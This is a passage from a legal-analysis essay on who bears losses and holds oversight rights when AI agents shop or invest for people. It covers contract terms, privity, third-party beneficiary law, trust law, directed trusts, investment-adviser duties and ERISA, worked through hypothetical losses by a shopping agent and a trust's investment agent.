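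Automatic alerts operate before the agent acts. Stern and Greenwood propose checkpoints that would serve much the same purpose as the legal interlock that Blycha and colleagues designed. Such a check runs as fast as the agent and handles a spending cap well, but it would allow the $450 laptop purchase unless someone had written a rule about cheaper identical offers. Too many false alarms would lower *d*, as too many approval requests do.

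Making actions reversible reduces *L* instead. If Mara can return a laptop for $30 in postage, a careful $2 review saves only 24 cents on average, and she may as well let the AI agent buy the laptop and check it herself when it arrives. A provider could add some reversibility itself by holding each order for an hour before paying. But it cannot retrieve a passport number sent to a stranger, and the trust company cannot undo a completed share sale at the old price, so those actions belong on the approval list even if errors are rare.

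Kolt also considers using AI agents to monitor other AI agents. He calls the idea promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and people who trust them may stop checking the agents' work themselves. Even good monitoring only identifies a problem, so the user still needs the suspension terms to stop it and the indemnity terms to recover the loss.

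### Who can bargain for these terms

The trust company can ask for most of the nine terms when it licenses its AI agent. The company may invest for hundreds of trusts, so the software firm has a reason to consider its requests. It can also afford staff to read logs and lawyers to draft an audit clause. Greenwood expects business customers to be the main market for explicit duties for similar reasons.

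Even standard business terms can give customers more rights than consumers get. Under its service terms, OpenAI may give administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise access to logs of how their staff use it. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's business customers can end the contract after notice of a material reduction in the service, if they act within five business days and give 30 days' written notice.

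But a business that signs without negotiating may be no better protected than a consumer when something goes wrong. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for its Business Edition, the customer is "solely responsible" for supervising its AI agents and for everything they do. Greenwood found that OpenAI's business agreement expressly rules out an agency relationship, while its consumer terms do not. A large customer, however, can ask for different wording.

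Mara can only accept the terms or use another provider. No company will rewrite its contract for a customer who pays $20 a month, and she has little reason to spend an evening comparing contracts over a possible $25 loss. Stern and Greenwood suggest standard terms that anyone could reuse, like the Creative Commons licences for creative works. They also imagine machine-readable terms with short summaries, so that users could filter for AI agents whose providers accept the role of legal agent. This would make comparison very easy, but it only helps if at least one provider offers better terms, and Greenwood found no such provider among the four he surveyed.

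### What unfair-terms law adds in the EU and UK

European law partly makes up for a consumer's lack of bargaining power. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally survives. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a similar test to both negotiated and non-negotiated terms. In both systems, courts generally do not review the price or the main subject of the contract if the business has stated it clearly.

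In its commentary on Anthropic's terms for developers, ConductAtlas notes that the directive may make liability caps unenforceable against consumers. The EU and UK laws also both list terms that let a business change a service without a valid reason as examples of terms that may be unfair. Neither law makes such a term automatically unfair, so a court would look at the whole contract. A $100 liability cap is easier to defend for a free chatbot that drafts birthday messages than for an AI agent with access to someone's bank card.

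Providers already write separate terms for Europe. Google told users in an e-mail about its July revision, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), that its European terms would reflect its obligation to supply legally required updates and would cover a new online withdrawal button. Users outside the European Economic Area got new disclaimers, including some about AI output. The European additions probably result more from other consumer statutes than from the unfair-terms directive, but they show that providers can offer different terms when the law requires them.

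Unfair-terms law mostly works by removing terms. If Mara lived in Dublin or Leeds, a court might strike out the cap and let her claim the full $400, but it would not add an action log, a working stop button or a commission notice to the contract. Jonas would gain even less, because the trust company is a business and these consumer rules do not protect it against the software firm. Even if the trust company negotiated good terms, he would still need a way to enforce a contract he never signed.

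## Contract rights of people who did not sign the contract

Suppose the trust company does negotiate good terms, including a promise by the software firm that its AI agent will never put more than 10% of a trust's money into one company's shares. The agent then puts 40% of Jonas's $400,000 into a single company, and the shares lose half their value. The trust loses $80,000. If the agent had kept to the limit and the rest of the money had held its value, the loss would have been $20,000. The broken promise cost the trust $60,000, but the software firm made that promise to the trust company, not to Jonas.

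Privity is the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The explanatory notes to the UK's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* say that the traditional rule prevented even a person the parties intended to benefit from enforcing the contract. Some exceptions are of little use to Jonas. A principal can enforce a contract that a legal agent made for it, but a trustee is not its beneficiary's agent. A party can also assign (transfer) its claim to someone else, but the trust company would have to agree and the licence may forbid it. The exception most likely to help him is the one for third-party beneficiaries, which varies from country to country.

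### Intended and incidental beneficiaries in the United States

Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019), in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, gives *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859) as a classic example of a third party enforcing a contract. Holly lent Fox $300, and in return Fox promised to pay Lawrence the $300 that Holly owed him. When Fox didn't pay, Lawrence could sue him, although the two had no contract.

Under the general test, now in section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an intended beneficiary can enforce a promise. To qualify, a person must show that giving them this right is "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties". They must also show either that keeping the promise would pay off a debt owed to them, as in Lawrence's case, or that the party who obtained the promise wanted them to benefit from it. Anyone else who would gain is an incidental beneficiary and cannot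 enforce the promise. The contract need not name the beneficiary. In *243-249 Holding Co. v Infante*, a New York court let a company try to prove that it was an intended beneficiary of a contract that did not mention it.

Jonas would have to show that the trust company wanted him to have the benefit of the 10% limit. *Goonewardene* suggests this would be hard, even though the company holds the money for him. Sharmalee Goonewardene worked for a travel company that had hired ADP to run its payroll. She sued ADP under that contract, alleging that it had miscalculated her pay. The California Supreme Court rejected her claim. It held that an outsider must show that they would benefit from the contract, that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting them sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The employer had hired ADP for its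 own benefit and could sue ADP itself. Employees could recover their full wages from the employer, and letting them all sue ADP as well would have raised the price of its services.

Most of this applies to Jonas. The trust company licenses the AI agent to do the company's work more cheaply, and can sue the software firm itself. Jonas's best reply is that an employer owes full wages no matter who made the mistake, while a trustee that chose and supervised the AI agent carefully may owe him nothing for the agent's error. The California court has been more willing to let people outside the contract sue when nobody else could bring the claim. In *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), it held that people who had lost an inheritance could sue the lawyer who drafted the will, because the client was dead.

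Investors did better in the Ninth Circuit's *Northstar Financial Advisors v. Schwab Investments* (2015). They alleged that a bond fund's adviser had broken the fund's investment rules, which included a limit on how much the fund could put into any one industry. Applying California law, the court held that the investors had adequately alleged that they were intended beneficiaries of the adviser's contract with the trust that ran the fund. It relied heavily on the investors' vote to approve the contract, which federal law requires.

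The Ninth Circuit's 2015 decision in *Northstar Financial Advisors v. Schwab Investments* only allowed the investors' claim to proceed, and it came four years before *Goonewardene*, which binds federal courts on California law. In 2018, the same court held that a federal securities statute barred the investors' class claims. Jonas also has no vote on the software licence. Under an ordinary licence, a court would therefore probably treat him as an incidental beneficiary.

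### The test in the 1999 Act

The *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999* applies in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland. Under section 1, a third party can enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. They can also enforce a term that purports to confer a benefit on them, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not intend them to be able to enforce it. In both cases, the contract must expressly identify the third party by name, class or description. They need not exist when the parties sign, so a licence could protect a beneficiary born after it is signed.

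If the licence doesn't expressly give beneficiaries a right, Jonas's best precedent is *Chudley v Clydesdale Bank* (2019). A bank had agreed with financial advisers, who turned out to be fraudsters, that it would hold investors' money in a segregated client account. According to XXIV Old Buildings, a barristers' chambers, the Court of Appeal let the investors enforce that agreement even though they hadn't known of it when they invested. St John's Chambers notes that the bank's letter mentioned only the bank, a developer and a solicitor. The court still found that the letter identified the investors, because it could interpret the written terms that way without implying new ones.

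Whether *Chudley* helps Jonas depends on the term. A promise to keep each trust's assets in a separate account closely resembles the bank's promise. A promise that the software will work 99.9% of the time benefits the trust company directly and Jonas only indirectly. The 10% limit is harder to classify because it protects trust money, but the licence may present it as a setting for the trust company's convenience.

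An investor's claim can also fail because of the kind of loss the investor suffered. Mondaq's *High Court considers interaction between the reflective loss principle and the Contracts* describes *Dekel v RE Capital* (2025), in which an investor in a failed property project sued its managers under the Act. The court held that the claim was barred because the investor's loss merely reflected the loss of a company in which the investor held shares. That rule concerns shareholders and probably wouldn't stop Jonas, but the software firm could similarly argue that the lost money belonged to the trust.

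### When a beneficiary can sue for the trust

When a trust suffers a loss, the trustee normally decides whether to sue. In the Connecticut Supreme Court's *Browning v. Van Brunt, DuBiago & Co., LLC* (2018), one of six siblings had become trustee of an $836,000 trust and drained it, leaving less than $70,000 by the others' account. They sued the trust's financial adviser for breach of contract because it had let her withdraw the money. The court held that they had no standing, since a beneficiary can sue an outsider on the trust's behalf only if the trustee is improperly failing to protect the beneficiary's interest. The siblings had never asked the new trustee to sue.

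Jonas should therefore first ask the trust company in writing to sue the software firm. The trust company may be reluctant, especially if a lawsuit would expose its own poor supervision. If it improperly refuses, he may be able to bring the trust's claim himself.

The law firm McGuireWoods describes another exception, from a California appeal, that lets a beneficiary sue an outsider who actively took part in a trustee's breach of trust or knowingly benefited from it. This could cover a software firm that secretly shared commissions with the trust company, but not one that made an honest programming mistake.

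### How the parties can limit or remove the right

Both the American and the English tests depend on what the parties intended, so one sentence saying that nobody else may enforce the contract will usually defeat Jonas's claim. Local Government Lawyer remarks that lawyers who encounter the 1999 Act in everyday work are often excluding it, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *High Court permits third party to enforce lender's rights under loan agreement* (2025) advises parties who want to prevent third parties from enforcing a contract to say so expressly. A software firm has good reason to put such a sentence in its standard terms, and the trust company has little reason to object, because it keeps its own rights.

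A statute can override the parties' wording. *Walton v Comfort Systems USA (Syracuse), Inc* (Judge Singas, 2026) concerned technicians who worked on fire alarms for public bodies in New York. State law guaranteed them the local prevailing wage, but some of their employer's contracts with customers said this wage was not due. The New York Court of Appeals held that the statute inserts a promise to pay it into every covered contract for the workers' benefit, so they could enforce that promise whatever the parties had written. A legislature could similarly insert a right to a log of an AI agent's actions into software licences.

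Even if the licence gives Jonas a right, the two companies may be able to change it before it becomes fixed. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries* explains that, under section 311 of the Restatement, they can do so until the beneficiary sues on the promise, relies on it to their detriment, or assents to it at either party's request. Section 2 of the 1999 Act requires the outsider's consent to a change once they have told the promisor that they assent to the term, or once they have relied on it and the promisor knew this or should have foreseen it. The contract can set different rules.

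Jonas can hardly rely on a term he has never heard of. The companies could raise the 10% limit to 50% by e-mail, and he might find out only after the loss. If he learned of the original limit in time, he could send the software firm a one-line message accepting the term. Under the Act's default rule, that message would protect him once the firm received it. In the United States, the same message would not be enough unless one of the companies had asked for it.

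A fixed right may still be worth less than it seems, because the software firm can raise the same defences against Jonas that it has against the trust company. Another textbook chapter, *Third-Party Beneficiaries*, discusses section 309 of the Restatement and gives fraud, mistake and illegality as examples. Section 3 of the 1999 Act has a similar rule that also covers set-off, the deduction of money that the other side owes.

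Suppose Jonas claims the $60,000. If the trust company owes the software firm $10,000 in licence fees, the firm may be able to deduct that and pay $50,000. If the licence caps liability at one year's fees of $25,000, Jonas can get no more than that. If the trust company itself switched off the 10% limit, he probably gets nothing.

In *Walton*, Singas confirmed that a shortened deadline for suing generally binds third parties, but refused to apply the contracts' one-year limit to claims for the guaranteed wages. According to Mondaq's *High Court finds claim brought by director under Contracts Third Party Rights*, a clause on where to sue may also bind third parties.

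The 1999 Act puts Jonas in a worse position than the trust company in one respect. Under another English statute, a business can't exclude liability for financial loss caused by its negligence unless the exclusion is reasonable. Section 7 of the 1999 Act removes that protection when an outsider uses the Act to sue over the negligent breach of a contract term.

### A clause for logs and suspension

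These limits weaken claims for money more than rights of oversight, because a liability cap restricts damages but does not reduce what an action log contains. Under the 1999 Act, an outsider can also ask for the same court orders as a party to the contract, including an order to perform the promise.

A useful clause would give any beneficiary the right to obtain the AI agent's action log for their trust within five working days, and the right to have the software firm suspend the agent's work for that trust. It would say that beneficiaries can enforce both rights directly, even if the licence generally excludes enforcement by third parties. The companies would have to give every beneficiary 30 days' notice before changing the clause.

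A right to see the AI agent's log is easier to grant than a right to suspend the agent. Suppose Jonas shared the trust with a sister who was happy with the agent. If he asked for the log, she would lose at most some privacy about payments to her. A suspension would affect her investments too. If the trust had $50,000 in cash waiting to be invested and the market rose 2% during a week's suspension, they would miss $1,000 in gains. They could lose far more if the suspension kept the agent from selling a collapsing share. The trust company would also object, because it has to treat both beneficiaries fairly and choosing investments is its job.

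One compromise would let any beneficiary stop new purchases for two working days. The trust company or a majority of the beneficiaries could extend the stop, and the trust company's staff could still sell shares during it.

The beneficiaries will probably bear much of the clause's cost in the end, whoever pays it at first. The court in *Goonewardene* expected the payroll company to pass its extra legal costs on to employers, and a software firm could do the same to trust companies, which charge their fees to trusts. A log is cheap to copy but may be expensive to interpret. If an expert charged $5,000 to review thousands of trades, that would be 1.25% of Jonas's trust. If a monitor charged $60,000 a year to watch the same AI agent across 300 trusts, each trust would pay $200, or 0.05% of a trust the size of his. These figures are illustrative, but sharing a monitor would save a large share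 of the cost at almost any price.

### A representative or an independent monitor

Bond markets have long dealt with the same problem, because thousands of investors may hold one company's debt. Bond contracts typically appoint a trustee to enforce the terms for all of them. An individual investor usually cannot sue unless the trustee has failed to act after holders of a set share of the debt, often 25%, asked it to and offered to cover its costs. This protects the borrower from many separate lawsuits, one of the risks to payroll companies that worried the California court.

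Collecting that many votes takes time, so a representative who waits for instructions could sensibly handle a lawsuit over the $60,000 but would be too slow to stop an AI agent that is trading now. A monitor who can suspend the agent without waiting for instructions when the log shows a breach, such as a holding above 10%, would work better. The monitor would also see the agent's work for all 300 trusts and might recognise a fault that looks like bad luck in one of them.

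English law can let such a monitor enforce a contract. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that in *HNW Lending v Lawrence* (2025), the High Court let a peer-to-peer lending business enforce a loan agreement that it was not a party to and that gave it no benefit. The agreement expressly granted the business that right, which was enough. Rahmat Lim's *English High Court clarifies third-party enforcement rights* adds that the business was acting for an unnamed lender. A county court had rejected a similar claim in 2024, and the High Court gave permission to appeal, so the point may not be settled. Section 302 of the American Restatement protects only people whom the parties meant to benefit, so an American monitor would be safer signing the licence as a party.

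Who appoints the monitor matters as much as what the monitor can do. In its 2015 decision, the Ninth Circuit called mutual funds "essentially puppets of the investment adviser", even though the law requires some independent directors on their boards. It quoted a newspaper's example of Joseph DiMartino, who counted as independent when he chaired the boards of Dreyfus's funds, although he had been president of the company for a dozen years. A monitor whom the software firm or the trust company could replace would be under similar pressure. The beneficiaries could instead elect the monitor for a fixed term, and the licence could bar anyone who had recently worked for either company.

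Jonas cannot write these rights into a licence between two other parties, and the trust company may not want the extra scrutiny. The person who sets up a trust could use the trust document to let the trustee use an AI agent only under a licence that gives the beneficiaries these rights.

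## Trustees and investment advisers who use AI on other people's assets

Even if the licence gives Jonas no rights, he has an advantage over Mara. The trust company is his trustee, so it owes him loyalty and care whether or not it uses an AI agent to pick shares. If the investing goes wrong, he knows that the trust company has to explain why. Mara, by contrast, has to show that the company behind her shopping agent owes her more than its terms of service promise.

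The pensions consultancy Hymans Robertson found that many professional trustee firms had built AI into how they manage pension schemes, while others used it only for back-office work or were still running pilots (Marchant, 2026, *AI adoption widespread amongst professional trustees*).

### What the Uniform Trust Code requires

Most American states have enacted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. The Colorado Bar Association's *Uniform Trust Code with Revisions through October, 2005* prints the text with the drafters' official comments. Under sections 804 and 806, a trustee must act prudently and use any special skills it has or claims to have. A trust company that advertises its investment expertise must therefore meet a professional's standard.

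Section 807 lets a trustee delegate what a prudent trustee of comparable skill could properly delegate. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the delegate, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the work. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* applies these duties to AI. Before licensing an AI agent, a trust company should examine the agent's track record, data, risk controls and conflicts of interest, and the software firm's expertise. The terms should specify which assets the agent may buy, how widely it must spread the money and which decisions are left to people. The review should cover model updates as well as returns, because an update can change how the agent invests.

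The terms also include the licence's liability clause. According to a comment summarised by the Colorado Bar Association, a delegation is unreasonable if the trustee accepts a clause that leaves the beneficiaries without recourse against an investment manager. A trust company that let the software firm cap its liability at $25,000 could be in breach for that reason alone, depending on how much money the agent manages. The comments also suggest that a trustee who hands investing to an outside manager may deserve a lower fee. If software now does much of the work, Jonas could fairly ask why his trust still pays the old fee.

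The Maine Legislature's *§813. Duty to inform and report*, one enacted version of section 813, requires a trustee to keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed, answer their reasonable requests promptly and report at least once a year. The report lists the trust's assets, with market values where feasible, and its receipts and payments. Some states give weaker protection. The Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* (2025), for example, allows the trust document to cut back the general duty to inform.

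The annual report need not explain how the trustee chose the investments, and under the official comments the report is ordinarily enough unless a beneficiary asks for more. The comments call for advance notice of some deals, such as sales of land or of a family business, because those assets are hard to value or replace. Listed shares are not, so the trust company can normally let the AI agent trade them without warning Jonas. He could argue that the decision to use an AI agent was itself a material fact he needed to know, but it would be simpler to write to the company and ask which agent it uses, what limits it set, when it last reviewed the agent's work and what the action log records for his trust.

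Under section 706, Jonas can ask a court to remove the trust company on grounds that include a serious breach of trust and persistent failure to run the trust effectively. According to the comments, a single act can be serious enough if it causes significant harm, and refusing to give a beneficiary information is a particularly good reason for removal because it may hide something worse. Consistently poor investment results compared with similar trusts can amount to persistent failure, but ordinary friction between trustee and beneficiary is not enough for removal.

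Section 1001 lists other remedies. In the Maine Legislature's version, *§1001. Remedies for breach of trust*, the court can order the trustee to do its job, produce accounts, repay money or give up its fee. It can also suspend the trustee or put someone else in charge of the assets. The court can act against a breach that "may occur", so Jonas does not have to wait for a loss. He can ask for these kinds of order while a request for removal is pending.

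### Is the AI agent a delegate or a tool?

Under Section 807, a trustee who delegates carefully isn't liable for what the delegate then does. In exchange, the delegate owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to follow the terms of the delegation. This exchange is fair if the delegate is a fund manager with assets and insurance, but if the delegate is software, the beneficiaries are left with nobody to hold liable.

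Palkowski thinks AI can probably be an "agent" for this purpose. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, from which section 807 takes its language, does not define the word, and courts have focused on how carefully the trustee acted. In the Pennsylvania case *In re Estate of Cooper*, for example, the court said that fiduciaries who had properly chosen, instructed and reviewed an investment agent were not responsible for its decisions.

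The rest of section 807 makes it hard to treat the AI agent itself as the delegate. By accepting the job, a delegate submits to the state's courts, and it owes a duty to the trust. Software can't do either. New Hampshire's version, which Counsel Stack's *Delegation by Trustee to an Agent* reproduces, allows delegation "to any person". A court is more likely to treat the AI agent as the trust company's tool, or the software firm as the delegate.

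| How the court sees it | What it examines | Who answers for an imprudent trade |
|---|---|---|
| The trust company used a tool | Whether the trade was prudent | The trust company |
| The trust company delegated to the software firm | Whether it chose, instructed and reviewed the firm carefully | The software firm if it broke the terms, and the trust company if it was careless |
| The trust company delegated to the software itself | Whether it chose, limited and reviewed the software carefully | Nobody, if the trust company was careful |

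Whether to treat the AI agent as a tool or the software firm as a fund manager should depend on who exercises investment judgment. JD Supra draws a similar line for trustees who want help with paperwork. The trustee still needs to monitor bookkeeping software closely, while a bank that holds the assets and keeps the accounts is only a "ministerial" agent, because the trustee has not given it investment discretion. If the trust company's staff set the strategy and can override each trade, the AI agent resembles the bookkeeping software. If the software firm sets the strategy and runs the agent on its own servers, the firm looks much more like a fund manager.

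Jonas would usually prefer the court to treat the AI agent as a tool, because he could then hold the trust company responsible for the quality of the trade itself. The one advantage to him of delegation to the software firm is that the firm would owe the trust a statutory duty, whatever rights the licence gave him. But it would normally be up to the trust company to enforce that duty.

A trustee can also rely on AI without choosing to, if the human fund manager it hires uses it. An article on LexBlog argues that trustees must know about a delegate's use of AI to take reasonable care, and that the terms of the delegation and the periodic review should both cover that use.

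### What a beneficiary can see in England

Brown explains in *AI and trusteeship* that the Trustee Act 2000, which applies in England and Wales, requires trustees to show reasonable care and skill, with more expected of professionals. They must consider whether investments are suitable and diversified, review them from time to time and take proper advice. They can appoint agents to manage assets, but an AI system cannot be one because the law assumes that a delegate can bear responsibility. The Act also requires trustees who delegate asset management to have a written agreement and a written policy for the manager to follow. They may accept a limit on the manager's liability only if it is reasonably necessary.

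Brown also argues that trustees' decisions need human judgment that current AI lacks, such as the judgment required in *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987). One beneficiary in that case was entitled to 46/80ths of a trust's shares in a hotel company. The court refused to let the trustees hand them over, because a controlling stake was worth more per share than the rest, and had the shares sold instead. Brown's claim is a risky basis for a legal rule, since a capable model could well notice the value of control. The argument about responsibility is much stronger, because an AI system has no money to compensate anyone for a wrong decision, however good its judgment is.

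Beneficiaries have a less certain right to information under English law than under section 813. The leading case is the Privy Council's *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), an appeal from the Isle of Man. Vadim Schmidt's father, a Lukoil executive, had helped to set up two trusts that received more than $105 million. After his father died without a will, Schmidt was paid about $14.6 million as administrator of the estate, and he wanted accounts that would show where the rest was.

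Courts had often based a beneficiary's access to documents on ownership of the trust property. The Privy Council instead based it on the court's power to supervise trusts, as Maitland Chambers' *Vadim Schmidt v Rosewood Trust Ltd* (2003) summarises. This allowed people like Schmidt, who would receive money only if the trustees chose to give it, to seek documents. But it also means, as Walls explains, that no beneficiary has an absolute right to any document. If the trustee refuses, the beneficiary has to persuade a judge. Holmes's *BX v. T* (2026) describes a 2025 appeal in which the court refused disclosure to someone the trustees had the power to add as a beneficiary but had not yet added.

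Whether a trustee must show Jonas an AI agent's records could depend on the kind of record. Trustees must keep accounts and show them to beneficiaries, but under *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964), which Brown cites, they need not disclose their reasons for a decision. A list of the AI agent's trades looks like part of the accounts. The reasoning text a model generates when choosing between shares looks more like reasons, so a trustee might refuse to hand it over. Jonas would answer that the rule protects the trustee's own deliberations, and that a model's output is evidence of how well the trustee supervised its software. On this argument, a trustee who insists that the AI agent is only a tool weakens its claim to keep the output private as if it were the trustee's own thinking.

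### Adding an overseer

The settlor (the person who sets up a trust) can give someone other than the trustee power over how it runs. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2017), a model statute for the states, calls this person a trust director. Older trust documents often say "adviser" or "protector". For Jonas's trust, the document could give a director three powers:

- to veto any purchase that would put more than 10% of the trust into one company;
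- to make the trust company suspend the AI agent;
- to replace the trust company with another trustee.

Under section 8 of the Act, a director who holds a power over investments owes the same duties as a trustee in that position. The trustee must take reasonable steps to comply with the director's decisions and is liable for complying only if doing so would be wilful misconduct. Michigan has narrowed the trustee's liability further, according to Greenleaf Trust's *Directed Trusts Welcome to the Situs Wars* (2026). The Act does not cover the power to replace a trustee, so the trust document should state the duties that come with that power.

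A veto leaves more responsibility with the trust company than a power to direct does. According to the Code's official comments, a trustee who receives a direction usually only has to carry it out. Under a veto, the trustee still proposes each investment and remains responsible for proposing sensible ones. A veto is therefore the safer power for Jonas to give a director, because the director and the trustee must then both be careful.

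Section 10 of the Act requires the trustee and the director to share information that relates to both their jobs, which should include the AI agent's log. But under section 11, unless the trust document requires it, neither has to monitor the other or tell Jonas that it would have acted differently. If the document gives "investments" to the director and "administration" to the trust company, each could say that supervising the software was the other's job. *The Fiduciary Vacuum* (Erskine, 2026) warns of a gap like this as trustees adopt AI while trust law is changing. Family Wealth Report advises families to check whether a trust director is really responsible for choosing and overseeing AI tools, and whether clauses excusing the trustee cover failures to supervise those tools. One sentence in the trust document naming who supervises the AI agent would prevent most of the problem.

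The software firm could be the director, but an AI agent can't, because the Act requires a person or other legal entity. If the trust document gave the firm the power to direct investments and the firm accepted, it would owe Jonas a trustee's duties directly, which it does not under the licence. The firm would probably refuse, or insist on terms that reduced those duties as far as the law allows.

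Jonas could also hold a veto himself. Under the Act, he would not be a fiduciary where the veto affected only his own interest. If he shared the trust with a sister, he would owe her a trustee's duties whenever his veto affected her money, unless he also legally represented her. Giving the veto to an outside director instead would spare him those duties, but the director would be entitled to reasonable pay. A fee of $2,000 a year, for example, would cost a $400,000 trust 0.5% of its assets annually.

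### The AI agent puts $120,000 into one stock

Suppose that on March 2 the AI agent sells a range of funds and puts 30% of the trust, $120,000, into one listed company. By March 20 the shares have fallen 40%, leaving the holding worth $72,000. Nothing else changes in value, so the trust has lost $48,000.

| Who | When they learn of it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trust director with a veto | Before the purchase, if large trades must wait | Refuse it |
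| Software firm | March 2, if it watches the agent's trades | Stop the agent, if the licence allows |
| Trust company | March 2 with an automatic alert; March 31 with only a quarterly review | Switch off the agent and sell the shares |
| Jonas | The following January, in the annual report, unless he asks sooner | Demand information and go to court |

The report may not tell Jonas much even then. If the trust company still holds the shares and prices have not moved again, it will show one company making up $72,000 of the $352,000, or about 20%. It need not mention that the figure was once 30% or that software chose the shares. The report can also limit his time to sue. Under section 1005 of the Code, a beneficiary has one year to sue after receiving a report that reveals a possible claim and states the deadline. The Colorado committee that reviewed the Code wanted to cut this to six months.

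Who bears the $48,000 loss depends on how the trust company used the AI agent and whether the purchase was prudent. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires trustees to diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to, so holding 30% in one stock would be hard to defend. But courts judge the decision by the circumstances on March 2, and under section 1003 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee who committed no breach is not liable for the trust's losses.

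| Situation | Who bears the $48,000 |
|---|---|
| The trust company used the agent as a tool, imprudently | The trust company |
| It delegated carefully to the software firm, which broke the terms; the licence caps liability at $25,000 | The software firm pays $25,000 and the trust loses $23,000 |
| It delegated, but never reviewed the firm's work | The trust company, if a review would have prevented the loss |
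| It proposed the purchase, and a director carelessly let it through | The trust company and probably the director |
| A director carelessly ordered the purchase | The director, and the trust company only for wilful misconduct |
| Special circumstances made the purchase prudent | The trust |

These figures ignore whatever a well-diversified portfolio would have lost over the same days.

Even if Jonas hears about the purchase on March 3, he can't order the trust company to sell. He can write to it with his concerns, which it must consider but need not act on. If it does nothing, he can ask a court to forbid it to hold so much of one stock or to suspend the company until a hearing, but the shares may have fallen by then. A judge can also make the trust pay some of the legal costs, which would come partly out of Jonas's own money. Mara can at least press "stop", though her legal position is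 weaker in most other ways.

The settlor may have chosen a trustee precisely because Jonas is young, bad with money or likely to argue with his sister, so trust law limits beneficiaries' powers in this way. But the law was built around trustees who made decisions slowly enough for a letter to influence them. An AI agent can rearrange a portfolio in seconds, so the right to an account afterwards protects Jonas less unless someone else has the power to act at once.

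### Investment advisers

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes investment advisers fiduciaries, even when the client has no trust. Under a 2019 interpretation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, seek good terms when it trades and monitor the account for as long as the relationship calls for it. It must also disclose its conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

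An investment adviser can use a contract to limit the services it provides, but not to remove its fiduciary duty to the client. It may agree to manage only a client's retirement account, or to write a single financial plan and do no further work. It may not have the client agree that it is not a fiduciary, or waive all conflicts of interest in advance. The SEC also thinks an ordinary client's contract can rarely, if ever, properly claim to excuse the adviser from liability that the law does not let the client waive. Mara's provider faces no such restrictions when it writes its terms of service.

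Automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, have the same duty. In 2017, SEC staff said they should tell clients that an algorithm manages the account and explain its assumptions, how it can go wrong and how much people are involved. Robo-advisers should also ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice, test the algorithm and monitor its performance.

The SEC has brought cases about both conflicts and supervision without needing a new law about AI. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that kept part of clients' money in cash, which earned income for Schwab's bank. The SEC found that they had misled clients about why the portfolios held so much cash. In January 2025 the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay a $90 million penalty. According to the SEC, Two Sigma's staff had recognised weaknesses in its investment models by March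 2019, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. It also repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule, described by Palkowski, that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts that led their software to put the firm's interests first. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so advisers can still rely on disclosure and consent in many cases where the rule would have made them remove the conflict.

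ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) warns about a human adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 accounts run by AI. In a working year of 2,000 hours, that leaves 12 minutes per account. ZwillGen argues that the fiduciary duty weakens as the human becomes less involved. That seems too strong, because the firm also owes the duty, however few people it employs. Still, 12 minutes a year would be poor evidence that the firm had monitored an account with care, unless it also had good automatic checks.

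Clients have limited ways to enforce this duty themselves. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can sue under the Act to cancel an adviser's contract and recover their fees, but not for damages. They must rely on state law or the SEC to recover their losses. The Act may not protect Jonas at all, because it excludes banks, and many trust companies count as banks.

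### Pension plans

If the $400,000 were in a private employer's pension plan, the US pensions statute ERISA would usually apply. Under ERISA, a company that controls a plan's assets or gives it investment advice for a fee is a fiduciary, whatever the company's contract calls it. ZwillGen suggests that the developer of an AI agent with power over money could therefore be a fiduciary even without a contract with the people whose money it is.

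This would help a pension saver a great deal, but it depends on who controls the AI agent. A firm that sells software and leaves the settings to the plan's managers has a good defence, but that defence is much weaker if the firm runs the agent itself and can change its strategy overnight. ERISA also lets a plan appoint an outside investment manager, which must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer and must accept in writing that it is a fiduciary. The plan's trustees are then generally not liable for the manager's choices if they appointed and monitored it prudently. Software could not give that written acceptance, so a person or firm with assets has to give it.

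ERISA is stricter than ordinary trust law about terms that excuse a fiduciary from liability. A trust document can relieve Jonas's trustee of liability for ordinary carelessness, though not for bad faith or reckless indifference. ERISA voids terms that relieve a fiduciary of its responsibility, although the fiduciary can buy insurance. Members can also sue to make a fiduciary restore the plan's losses. But where a plan lets members choose their own investments, its fiduciaries are often not liable for losses that result from a member's choice. A saver who had a personal AI agent pick funds from the plan's menu could therefore be unable to recover the resulting losses from those fiduciaries.

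### Could software be the trustee?

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot own a trust's assets, sign its contracts or pay for a breach of trust. If a settlor named an AI system as sole trustee, a court would normally appoint a person or company rather than let the trust fail.

Some lawyers would like to change this. Anselmo Reyes, whose work Brown discusses, thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee and would be cheaper and more consistent than people. Human "protectors" would assist it, and contractual remedies would deal with programming errors. But Jonas would usually have no contract to rely on, and a protector would help him only if the law or the trust document made the protector responsible for the AI system's mistakes.

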